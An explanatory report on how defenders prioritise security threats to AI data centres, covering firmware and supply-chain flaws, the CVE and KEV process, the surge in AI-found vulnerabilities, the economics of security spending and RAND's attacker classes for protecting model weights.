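# Deciding which security threats to AI infrastructure to address first

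## What AI infrastructure consists of and where it can be attacked

AI infrastructure is the equipment, software and physical plant that companies use to train AI models and then run them for customers. Most of it stands in data centres, large buildings full of servers with their own power and cooling. Leading developers use clusters of hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich write in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is a think tank.)

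Defenders of AI infrastructure know of more weaknesses than they can repair. They therefore practise *triage*, which means ranking the problems, spending effort where it prevents the most harm, and knowingly leaving the rest for later. To rank well, they need to know what the parts are, who makes them and what an attacker could get from each. An attacker might want to steal something, sabotage the system by corrupting its results or damaging machines, or just stop the service.

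### The layers of an AI data centre

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of a site into four zones: computing, data storage, access from outside, and management. Dividing it by component is more useful for triage, because each kind of component has its own suppliers and is repaired in its own way.

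The computing happens on accelerators, chips that perform many arithmetic operations at once. Nvidia and AMD sell graphics processing units (GPUs), while Google and Amazon design their own chips. Server makers build the chips into complete machines, such as HPE's Cray XD670, an AI training server with eight Nvidia H100 or H200 GPUs. A running model sits in the accelerator's memory, which makes theft the obvious aim. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if software fails to clear that memory after a job, the next customer on the same chip may be able to read what is left. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a laboratory attack in which researchers with physical access to a GPU read the unencrypted traffic between it and the rest of the server and recovered an entire model. Sabotage is also possible, as other researchers have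 disturbed GPU memory in ways that made a model much less accurate.

Beneath the operating system, each server runs *firmware*, the built-in software that starts and controls its components. Some of it runs on the *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board. Administrators use it to switch the server on and off remotely, monitor its temperature and power draw, and install updates, whatever state the operating system is in. An attacker who takes over the controller can do the same. Guo and Tomlinson place firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre, partly because malicious firmware can survive a reinstalled operating system and even a new disk. *A Historic First*, a post by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes a 2019 demonstration on rented cloud servers in which tampered controller firmware remained when a server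 passed from one customer to the next.

AMI is one of the companies that write this firmware. Its controller software runs in machines from Asus, Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Nvidia and others, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*. A single mistake at AMI can therefore affect customers of many competing server makers.

Several networks connect the servers. Links such as Nvidia's NVLink join the accelerators within a rack, and high-speed networks such as InfiniBand join the racks. A separate management network carries administrators' commands to the controllers. An intruder can use any of these to eavesdrop or to move between machines, and IAPS points out that stolen files could leave through the management network as well as the main one. Some companies now train one model across several sites, as Microsoft does over dedicated fibre, and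 the long-distance links give an eavesdropper more places to try to intercept traffic. At the edge of the site, a gateway receives customers' requests. Attackers can slow the service or bring it down by flooding the gateway with requests that take a lot of computation to answer.

The software that trains and serves models comes from many sources. Chip makers supply the layer that lets programs use their hardware, such as Nvidia's CUDA. Open-source libraries such as PyTorch run on top of that layer, as do schedulers such as Kubernetes, which assign jobs to machines. Cloud companies often run several customers' jobs on shared hardware and separate them with *containers*, isolated environments in which each program can access only its own files. A flaw in this separation can let one customer reach another's data. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed such a flaw in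 Nvidia's Container Toolkit. The Atlantic Council (2026), a think tank, cites it as a case where customers were at risk whichever cloud provider they used.

All this machinery exists to produce and use *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without having paid to train it, and IAPS puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. Weights fill terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and they are harder to transfer covertly than a short document. Operators can make this harder still by capping how fast data may leave the building. Training data is also worth stealing, and an attacker who alters it can degrade the model or plant a hidden trigger. Model files from outside can also run an attacker's code when somebody loads them. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more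 than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, that exploited a weakness in a common file format to do this.

AI infrastructure also includes the equipment that keeps the machines running: transformers, backup power, pumps, chillers and the industrial computers that control them. Most of it comes from electrical and mechanical manufacturers, not from chip or software companies. An attack on this equipment would mainly cause an outage, though measurements of power draw can also help an attacker infer secrets such as encryption keys. Guo and Tomlinson mention attacks on power and cooling but leave them to a separate NIST effort. IAPS is more worried, because AI data centres depend on some components from China and because someone could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before it is installed.

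### How one flaw moves from discovery to repair

A *vulnerability* is a weakness in software, hardware or a process that an attacker could use. An *exploit* is the code or technique that uses it, and a *patch* is a change to the product that removes the vulnerability. A vulnerability counts as *exploited* once there is a reliable report that an attacker has used it against a real system. A flaw in AMI's controller firmware went through all of these stages in 2025.

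Eclypsium had studied AMI's controllers for years and had already reported serious flaws in them when its researchers discovered that an outsider could get past the login on Redfish, the interface through which administrators control servers remotely. The outsider would then have full control of the machine and could install malicious software, alter firmware or damage components by changing voltages. Eclypsium also described a worse case, in which an attacker uses one controller to send commands to all the others on the same management network and keeps every server rebooting. Eclypsium sells protection against this sort of attack, so readers may want to discount its more dramatic language. The controller's powers are not in doubt, however, since Guo and Tomlinson describe much the same ones.

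The flaw then needed an identifier. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program gives one to each publicly disclosed vulnerability so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same thing. Under the programme's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), authorised organisations assign the identifiers and publish the records. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, which sponsors the programme, counted more than 460 of these organisations by September 2025. Many are suppliers that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. When a supplier has no such authority and will not request an identifier, the discoverer can apply to MITRE, the non-profit organisation that assigns them as a last resort. The Record reported in 2025 that voluntary contributors provide about 90% of the CVE database's content.

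AMI, which can assign CVE numbers itself, reserved CVE-2024-54085 in November 2024 and published the record, the CVE Program's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), on 11 March 2025. The record lists the affected firmware versions and gives the flaw a CVSS severity score of 10 out of 10. AMI had patches ready that day. The Hacker News (2025) reported at the time that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

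NIST's analysts run the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where they add scores and product data to CVE records in a form that scanning tools can read. The NVD entry *CVE-2024-54085* lists the affected AMI firmware versions and a series of NetApp products, and it links to NetApp's own advisory. Scanning tools can use the product list to match the flaw to a customer's NetApp equipment automatically.

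AMI's patches reach data centres through the server makers, each of which has to issue an update for its own models. HPE published a critical update for the Cray XD670, an AI training server, on the same day as AMI's announcement (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025). Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) is dated 25 April, 45 days after AMI's announcement, and says that the corrected firmware "will be available" on the company's product pages. Two operators with equally diligent staff could therefore have patched their servers weeks apart, only because they had bought from different makers.

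Only the operator can take the last step. Its staff have to find out which servers contain the flawed controller, obtain the right firmware for each model, test it and install it across the site.

On 24 June CISA recorded that attackers were exploiting the flaw and could automate the exploitation. The next day CISA (2025) added it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. According to Eclypsium, it was the first management-controller flaw on the list. Federal civilian agencies had until 16 July to apply the supplier's fix or stop using the product. The fix was by then more than three months old. Operators that had installed it in March didn't need to do anything more, but those that had waited for proof of attacks now had to install it while attackers were exploiting the flaw, and the attacks may have started well before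 CISA recorded them.

The catalog is deliberately short, which explains why so many defenders start with it. By the Atlantic Council's count, it held 1,551 vulnerabilities in March 2026, compared with 339,010 in the NVD, or fewer than one for every 200.

### Weaknesses with no number and no patch

That sequence depends on the CVE number, and many weaknesses never get one. Cloud providers fix many flaws in their own services without telling anyone, because customers have nothing to install. Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would issue CVE numbers for critical flaws of this kind, but each company decides what counts as critical. The Atlantic Council notes that a flaw without a CVE number cannot enter the KEV catalog, even if attackers are using it.

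*Supply-chain compromise*, meaning an attack that reaches its target through a supplier's software, hardware or service, fits the system even less well. The AMI flaw reached data centres through suppliers, but it does not qualify because it was a product defect that no attacker had planted.

In December 2022, for example, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the main public index of Python software. A genuine component of PyTorch's test releases had the same name, and the standard installation tool preferred the public index, so people who installed those releases got the malicious package. It collected usernames, system files and the contents of users' home directories, and sent them to the attacker. There was no bug to fix, because the package did what its author intended. Anyone who had installed it needed to remove it and assume that the attacker now had whatever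 was on the machine.

The gap is wider for hardware. A CVE record describes a product and a range of versions. The AMI record, for example, covers MegaRAC firmware from 12.0 up to 12.7 and from 13.0 up to 13.5. If someone adds a component to a power unit on its way to a data centre, the altered unit has the same model number as the untouched ones, so no scanner will detect it and no update can remove the added part. The operator has to find and replace the unit, or reduce the risk beforehand by inspecting deliveries and choosing suppliers carefully. Many servers contain a *hardware root of trust*, a protected component that verifies firmware before it runs. It can detect altered firmware, but it can't inspect a cable or a cooling pump.

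### Who does the ranking

An operator's security team has to decide which repairs to make first. For the AMI flaw, it would have made sense to start with controllers that could be reached from the internet. SecurityWeek reported that Eclypsium found more than 1,000 such AMI controllers and thought many more were open to attackers already inside a network. The team also has to consider the disruption a repair could cause. A single failed server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks, so a badly timed repair may cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

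Suppliers make their choices before their customers do, and customers rarely see those choices. AMI decides which firmware versions to fix, and a server maker decides which models get the update first. A cloud provider decides whether to disclose a flaw publicly.

Government agencies mostly cannot repair anything in a private data centre, so they start by prioritising their analysts' time. CISA's staff judge which reports of exploitation are solid enough for the KEV catalog, and NIST's staff work through incoming CVE records. *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST asked the public in August 2026 how it should modernise the database. Agencies can also decide what the state buys and on what terms, which means ranking suppliers and whole classes of equipment instead of individual flaws. IAPS wants a security standard for AI data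 centres that governments could write into their purchasing and export rules, and it wants the US Department of Commerce to map which components come from China.

Legislators decide what to fund and what to require. In the summer of 2026, Congress was considering whether to give the CVE Program a formal legal basis. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA officials warned against rules so rigid that the programme could not adapt.

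An operator and a government can reasonably rank the same weakness differently. If a foreign state steals a model's weights, the company loses its investment, but some of the damage falls on competitors and national security. IAPS argues that, for this reason, private firms are likely to spend too little on security. CISA's July deadline for the AMI flaw bound only federal civilian agencies, so it did not change commercial AI companies' incentives.

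## Why complete coverage is impossible

To repair every weakness in a data centre, an operator would need enough staff to keep up with new discoveries, a way to find flaws that nobody has discovered yet, and a reason to pay for it all. Better repair tools may ease the staff shortage, but the limits on finding flaws will remain because they are mathematical and physical. Whether full protection is worth its price depends on how soon extra spending costs more than the losses it prevents.

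### Flaws arrive faster than operators fix them

Suppose a security team learns of 1,000 flaws in its equipment each month and can repair 700. The backlog grows by 300 a month. If researchers start finding twice as many flaws and the team stays the same size, the backlog grows by 1,300 a month, more than four times as fast. That adds 15,600 unrepaired flaws in a year.

The number of newly recorded flaws doubled in 2026. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for the year by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). CVE.ICU, a site that also tallies the records, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026), a newsletter from Cisco's threat research unit Talos, put the total at just over 70,000 at the end of September, so almost 30,000 more came out in about six weeks. Josh Bressers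 of VulnCheck attributes most of the new records to people searching code with AI. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), also from Talos, reports that Microsoft's advisories rose from about 100 a month before June to 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

These totals exaggerate the work facing any one operator, since nobody runs all the software the totals cover. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, adds that the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue identifiers, so part of the growth is only better record-keeping. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) relays advice that owners should expand their security programmes in line with the software they run and ignore the CVE count. But teams still have to work out which records concern them, with less help now that NIST no longer analyses every record in full.

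Repair rates are better evidence of a shortage. The more than 13,000 organisations covered by Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43, as CyberScoop reported. Organisations partly repaired another 58% and left 16% alone, according to the technology site Blizine (2026). The 26% and the 43 days also appear in CISA's own publications, but Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) traces both to Verizon. These figures are worrying because most defenders try to fix the catalog's flaws first.

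A simple explanation for the decline is that organisations had more to fix. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the median organisation had roughly 50% more critical flaws to deal with. AI-assisted discovery does not explain the decline, since Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out that Verizon's data come from before the surge.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Qualys counts *instances*, meaning one flaw on one machine. Over four years, instances of KEV flaws among its customers rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. The number still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw rose from 31 million to 184 million. The share still open at that point fell from about 45% to 35%, but the number grew about sixfold. Some of the growth may reflect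 a longer catalog or more machines under Qualys's scanners. Qualys also sells automated repair, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that extra staff can't close the gap. Even so, the arithmetic is the same as in the example above.

The importance of a 43-day median repair time is harder to judge because estimates of how soon exploitation starts differ. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days. If Rapid7's figure is closer to the truth, a typical repair comes weeks too late.

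### The ledger of AI-found flaws

Software makers have backlogs too, and operators can't install a fix until someone has written it. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also reports flaws directly to *maintainers*, the people who look after open-source projects, and keeps a public ledger of what it has found.

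Anthropic had reported thousands of flaws by early November, but the ledger showed only 217 marked as fixed, according to a VulnCheck review covered in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), reports that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November and marked only 15 more as fixed.

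VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, overstates the problem by calling this damning. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked its numbers against Anthropic's dashboard and found the more favourable figure of 629 flaws for which maintainers had released fixes, including some where they never answered Anthropic's report. But that is about 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic says it has reported to 680 projects. Most of the ledger's 37,966 findings are still unchecked candidates, so the jump of nearly 12,000 does not mean 12,000 more real flaws.

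Most of the delay comes from checking. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its staff had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. Maintainers then have to check the reports again. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes this work on curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Assessing a report takes hours or days, but the fix is usually quick once somebody has confirmed the flaw. By VulnCheck's count, of 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's scanner, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, while nine were still pending.

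A backlog of unpublished flaws is less safe now that other people are more likely to find the same ones. The ledger had two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve, and gives this as a reason for shortening the time a software maker has before Anthropic publishes a flaw. From January 2027, the limit for serious flaws will fall from 90 days to 30.

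### Why no inspection can find every flaw

Hiring more staff would not make coverage complete, because no general method can find every flaw in every program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to essentially any question about what a program does.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever leak a password. Suppose one could. If a program leaks nothing, adding an instruction at the end that leaks the password creates a new program that leaks it if the original stops, and doesn't otherwise. The checker could therefore tell whether any such program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

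This proof assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all, but a single kilobyte of memory already has 2^8192 states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. The proof rules out a tool that always gives the right answer about every program, but it does not rule out showing that one particular program is safe. Any real tool will miss some flaws, raise some false alarms or sometimes fail to reach an answer. Better AI models can make all three failures rarer, but they cannot eliminate them all.

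*Formal verification* uses the exception for particular programs. Engineers specify precisely what a program should do, then construct a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that the code meets the specification. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes such a proof for a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C code. The proof took around 20 person-years and rules out whole categories of error that testing could only make less likely. The Linux kernel, which runs on most AI servers, has tens of millions of lines.

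A proof also doesn't cover anything outside the specification and its assumptions. The seL4 team assumed, for instance, that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested how much such assumptions matter and found 16 bugs in three verified systems, mostly where verified code met unverified code. If AI makes proofs much easier to produce, operators could verify far more software, but somebody would still have to specify the right properties, and a proof about code can't stop a thief who has a valid password. For now, verification makes most sense for small components that everything else depends on, such as the code that checks firmware before it runs.

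Hardware is even harder to check, because a buyer cannot read a chip the way an engineer reads source code. Testing the chip's behaviour is not enough, since a hidden function might respond to only one input. If that input were 128 bits long, a machine testing a billion inputs a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all.

Looking inside the chip works better but still has limits. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) compared microscope images of four chips with the original design files and found 37 of the 40 places where the two differed. However, the buyer of an accelerator rarely has the design files. The method also destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample, and the other chips in the shipment may be different. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker et al., 2013) showed that a designer could weaken a chip's random-number generator without adding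 any transistors or wires, and that the altered design would still pass its built-in tests. Other researchers later found ways to detect such changes. Inspection is worth paying for because it makes tampering riskier and more expensive for the attacker, but a clean result doesn't prove that a device has no hidden functions.

### Why full protection costs more than it saves

Even an operator that could find and fix everything would usually do better to stop earlier. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb set out the standard model of this choice in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). A firm would lose an amount *L* in a successful attack. With its present defences the probability of such an attack is *v*, so its expected loss is *vL*. If the firm spends another *z* on security, the probability falls to *S*(*z*), and the net benefit is

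(*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*.

A firm should stop spending on security when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. Suppose a successful attack would cost $100 million and has a 20% chance of happening, for an expected loss of $20 million. Each $2 million of security spending halves the remaining probability. The first $2 million cuts the expected loss by $10 million, the second by $5 million and the third by $2.5 million. A fourth would cut it by only $1.25 million, less than the $2 million spent, so the firm stops at $6 million and accepts a 2.5% chance of a successful attack.

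Gordon and Loeb modeled the probability of a breach, *S*(*z*), after an organization spends *z* on security. For two broad families of formulas for *S*, they found that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss without that spending. The simplest case shows where 1/*e* comes from. If every dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, then *S*(*z*) = *v* × *e*^(−*kz*), where *v* is the initial probability of a breach and *k* measures how effective the spending is. If a breach would cost *L*, the best amount to spend is ln(*kvL*)/*k*. Spending isn't worthwhile when *k* is very small, and a little is enough when *k* is very large. The best amount peaks at *k* = *e*/(*vL*), where it equals *vL*/*e*, or 1/*e* of the expected loss.

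Yuliy Baryshnikov proved in 2012 that the same limit holds whenever the fraction of remaining risk that each extra dollar removes never increases. When that fraction does increase, the limit can fail. In 2006, Jan Willemson constructed an example that meets Gordon and Loeb's original conditions but where the best amount to spend is up to 50%. By loosening the conditions slightly, he got arbitrarily close to 100%. Kjell Hausken showed in the same year that the limit can also fail when early spending achieves little and later spending achieves a lot. This could realistically happen in a data centre, where separating the management network from everything else may do little good until the operator closes the last connection between them.

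The 37% limit is also a poor guide for a company guarding valuable model weights, even where the mathematics holds. Gordon and Loeb assumed that the firm cares only about average losses, and they excluded catastrophic ones. They also left out the harm that stolen weights could do to others. In a 2015 extension, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added losses to outsiders and found that these could justify additional spending of up to 37% of the expected outside loss. If that loss is several times the company's own, the best budget for society could exceed the company's entire expected loss.

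The case against complete coverage holds even without the 37% figure, as long as returns diminish, meaning that the last bit of risk costs more to remove than the first. If every bit cost the same to remove and was worth removing, the firm should remove all of it. Diminishing returns seem likely in AI data centres, where the easy repairs are software updates and the hard ones involve replacing equipment or interrupting a training run. Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm may get more for its money by protecting a moderately vulnerable asset than the most vulnerable one, which may be extremely expensive to protect.

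### How the backlog could shrink

Dontje argues that the current surge in vulnerability discoveries will end because the supply of old code is limited. AI models are finding familiar kinds of flaw in libraries written years or decades ago, and they have not found a new kind. Once maintainers have repaired the old code and developers routinely check new code with AI before release, discoveries should fall. Talos offers format-string flaws, a type of mistake in how programs handle text, as a precedent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Researchers recognised them as a new class in 2000, and discoveries rose until 2005 and then declined.

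This is plausible if the code and the search method stay fixed, but developers keep adding code, and a stronger model may find flaws that today's models miss. The precedent is also imperfect, because compilers can catch many format-string mistakes automatically, so prevention may explain as much of the decline as exhaustion does. Even if Talos is right, the backlog will remain after the surge of new flaws ends. If arrivals in the earlier example fell to 500 a month, the team would reduce its backlog of 15,600 flaws by only 200 a month and would need six and a half years to clear it. Attackers can still use old flaws in the meantime. Rosendahl found that a third of the additions to the KEV catalog in 2026 were flaws with CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier.

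Automated repair would let a team fix more flaws. Anthropic already sends a patch or a workaround with its reports where it can. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) describes a company statement about a much larger effort on Anthropic's own systems. An "issue" may be much less serious than a vulnerability with a CVE number, but the total suggests that a company can move quickly when it controls both the software and the machines. Most data-centre operators don't control the firmware on their servers or when its makers release updates. Anthropic itself expects that some flaws, including those in critical infrastructure software, will take longer to fix than its new deadlines allow. Operators would also still have to test each automated fix before installing it.

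Removing whole classes of flaw would be the most lasting improvement. In *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?*, Catanzaro (2026) argues that even experienced developers cannot write secure code in languages such as C and C++, where a small mistake can let an attacker corrupt a program's memory. Languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Google's Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in six years, mainly because developers wrote new code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone.

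That is strong evidence that prevention works, and it solves part of the capacity problem because nobody has to triage a flaw that no longer occurs. But prevention removes only one class of flaw at a time. A safer language would not have prevented the 2025 AMI flaw, a logic error that let outsiders bypass a login. Nor would it help with a malicious package or an altered power unit.

### When ranking works

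Since a backlog will remain, the order of repairs matters if some flaws are more likely to be used, or would do more damage, than others. Suppose attackers will use 14 of 1,000 flaws, and a team can repair 100. If the team chooses at random, it will repair one or two of the 14 on average. If it can rank the flaws well enough to put 12 of the 14 in its first 100, it will repair those 12 with the same effort. If attackers were equally likely to use any of the 1,000, ranking them by likelihood would do no better than chance, but the team could still start with the flaws that would do the most damage.

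VulnCheck reports that about 1.4% of flaws are exploited, a share that has stayed stable as the total has grown. Its catalog of exploited flaws had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November. The share is similar for flaws that AI discovered, at about 1% in July (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Attackers had used three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release when Talos counted. Hinton relays Talos's explanation that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets and can use the same ones against many organisations.

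The 1.4% figure is uncertain. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because changes in who can issue CVE numbers affect only the number published. Catalogs also lag behind attacks, so some of this autumn's flaws will be added later. Geer (2019) describes a chain of fractions in which some lines of code are wrong, some of those are vulnerable, attackers exploit some of those, and defenders learn about only some of the attacks. The true exploited share must therefore be higher than the known one, by an unknown amount. The trend in that share is also uncertain. In *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, Woollacott (2026) reports that Talos found additions to the KEV catalog grew 37% in a year while CVE records grew 105%, but that Google's count of exploitation grew by almost 100%.

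Still, even if the true share of flaws that attackers exploit is several times the known share, they would be ignoring most flaws. CISA's experience at one large civilian agency also suggests that a team can safely put off most of its work. Tenable reports that only 1% of the instances there were in the most urgent category, while more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

These averages mostly describe attackers who will accept any victim. An attacker who wants one company's model weights can study that company's systems and needs only one flaw that works. If an operator has deferred 1,000 flaws, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting such an attacker in, the chance that at least one works is 63%. Repairing half of them, which might take the team months, reduces it only to 39%. If the attacker instead has to get through three separate barriers, each with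 the original 63% chance of failing, the chance of getting through all three is 25%, even with no repairs. This is why Dontje recommends several layers of defence alongside repairs. The layers have to be independent, because barriers that run the same supplier's firmware may all fail to the same flaw.

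## Choosing which assets and attackers to plan for

An operator can't sensibly decide which flaws to repair first or how many barriers to build until it knows what it most needs to protect. That depends on who would bear the loss. Guo and Tomlinson describe three parties in a shared data centre with different concerns. Customers want their data to stay private, the owner of a model wants nobody to steal its weights or tamper with them, and the company that runs the building worries about malicious code that its customers might bring in. A flaw that lets one customer read another's memory could be a disaster for the customer whose memory is exposed, even while every machine in the building keeps running normally.

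Some losses are also easier to reverse than others. An operator can restart a crashed server or, if someone notices in time, restore a corrupted file from a backup. It can't undo the theft of a model, because the thief keeps a copy. An estimate of the harm from a theft therefore has to cover the model's whole useful life, while an outage costs money only until service and any delayed work are restored.

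### RAND's five classes of attacker

Once an operator has chosen the asset, it has to decide which attackers to plan for. The usual framework comes from RAND, a US research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers only the theft of weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 *attack vectors*, or ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. They sorted these into nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing it, AI-specific attacks, unusual access to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Most of the 38 have been used in real attacks, though not necessarily against AI companies.

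The researchers then divided attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, defined as the protection that would probably stop attackers in that class.

| Class | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
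| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, or insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but far more access | SL3 |
| OC4 | State-backed groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

For every pairing of vector and class, RAND gives a feasibility score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. These three rows show how much the choice of attacker matters:

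| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws that already have a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A company that plans only for OC2 can set aside bribery and planted employees and concentrate on installing patches. If it adds OC3, bribery becomes as feasible as attacking unpatched software. Against OC5, all three routes have the top score, so the company has to vet job applicants as seriously as it updates its servers.

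The same thing happens across the whole table. RAND treats a vector as feasible for a class if it scores above 1. By that test, 10 of the 38 vectors are feasible for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The biggest jump is between OC2 and OC3, the first class that includes insiders. Nine vectors are feasible only for states, although RAND gives the number as eight in its text. They include armed break-ins and *side-channel attacks*, which infer secrets from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions. No score falls as attackers become more capable, so a company that plans for states still has to deal with everything that criminals can do.

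These scores are rough, because most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors and they agreed much less about states than about weaker attackers. The scores also assume a victim with only SL1 protection, so an operator should treat them as a starting order and revise it as its defences improve. An attack counts as a "success" even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a score of 5 does not mean an 80% chance of losing the model. An operator can still be at risk from a vector that scores 1, because many attackers may try it.

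The table's age is another problem. RAND gave amateurs a 1 for finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws and did not mark that vector as one that might change quickly. AI models have since found thousands of such flaws, so the score is probably too low now.

### What each security level asks for

RAND assigns each defence to the lowest security level (SL) at which the attack it counters becomes feasible, then adjusts the assignment on expert advice. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as frequent updates, strong logins and encrypted storage. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 adds an insider-threat programme, restricts how staff can interact with the weights and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and puts the most important protections in hardware, because a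 state may know of many software flaws that defenders don't. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps weights that are not in production use on a completely isolated network.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible for the time being, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 sites that operators could build today with proven technologies. These sites would run finished models, however. A training site is harder to secure because researchers need to keep changing the model and its code.

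The 2024 levels were also only guidance, and RAND said explicitly that they were not a complete standard. Customers and regulators need more precise requirements to verify a company's claim to have reached SL3. RAND has been working on these, and Jair Aguirre presented its SL3 standard at a workshop on AI data centres in July 2026, according to the programme (NIST, 2026).

Existing security standards do not fill the gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used ones, including NIST's SP 800-53 and the international standard ISO 27001, with the needs of a site where one company trains frontier models, and concludes that they were not written with such a site in mind. For example, conventional defences inspect traffic as it enters or leaves a building, but most traffic in a training cluster passes between accelerators, at speeds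 that ordinary inspection tools may be unable to handle.

Another gap is the protection of *checkpoints*, the copies of a partly trained model that the operator saves regularly so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. These copies are portable, and the Foundation for American Innovation finds that existing standards give too little guidance on who may read or change them. A company could pass a conventional audit and still leave its most valuable files in storage that many employees can reach. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding AI-specific requirements, which is quicker than writing a new standard. It also wants operators to give checkpoint storage and the management network their strictest protection.

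### When the secret is an idea

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's original list to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computation language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole two years of insights it didn't already have could gain as much as it would from having eight times the computing power.

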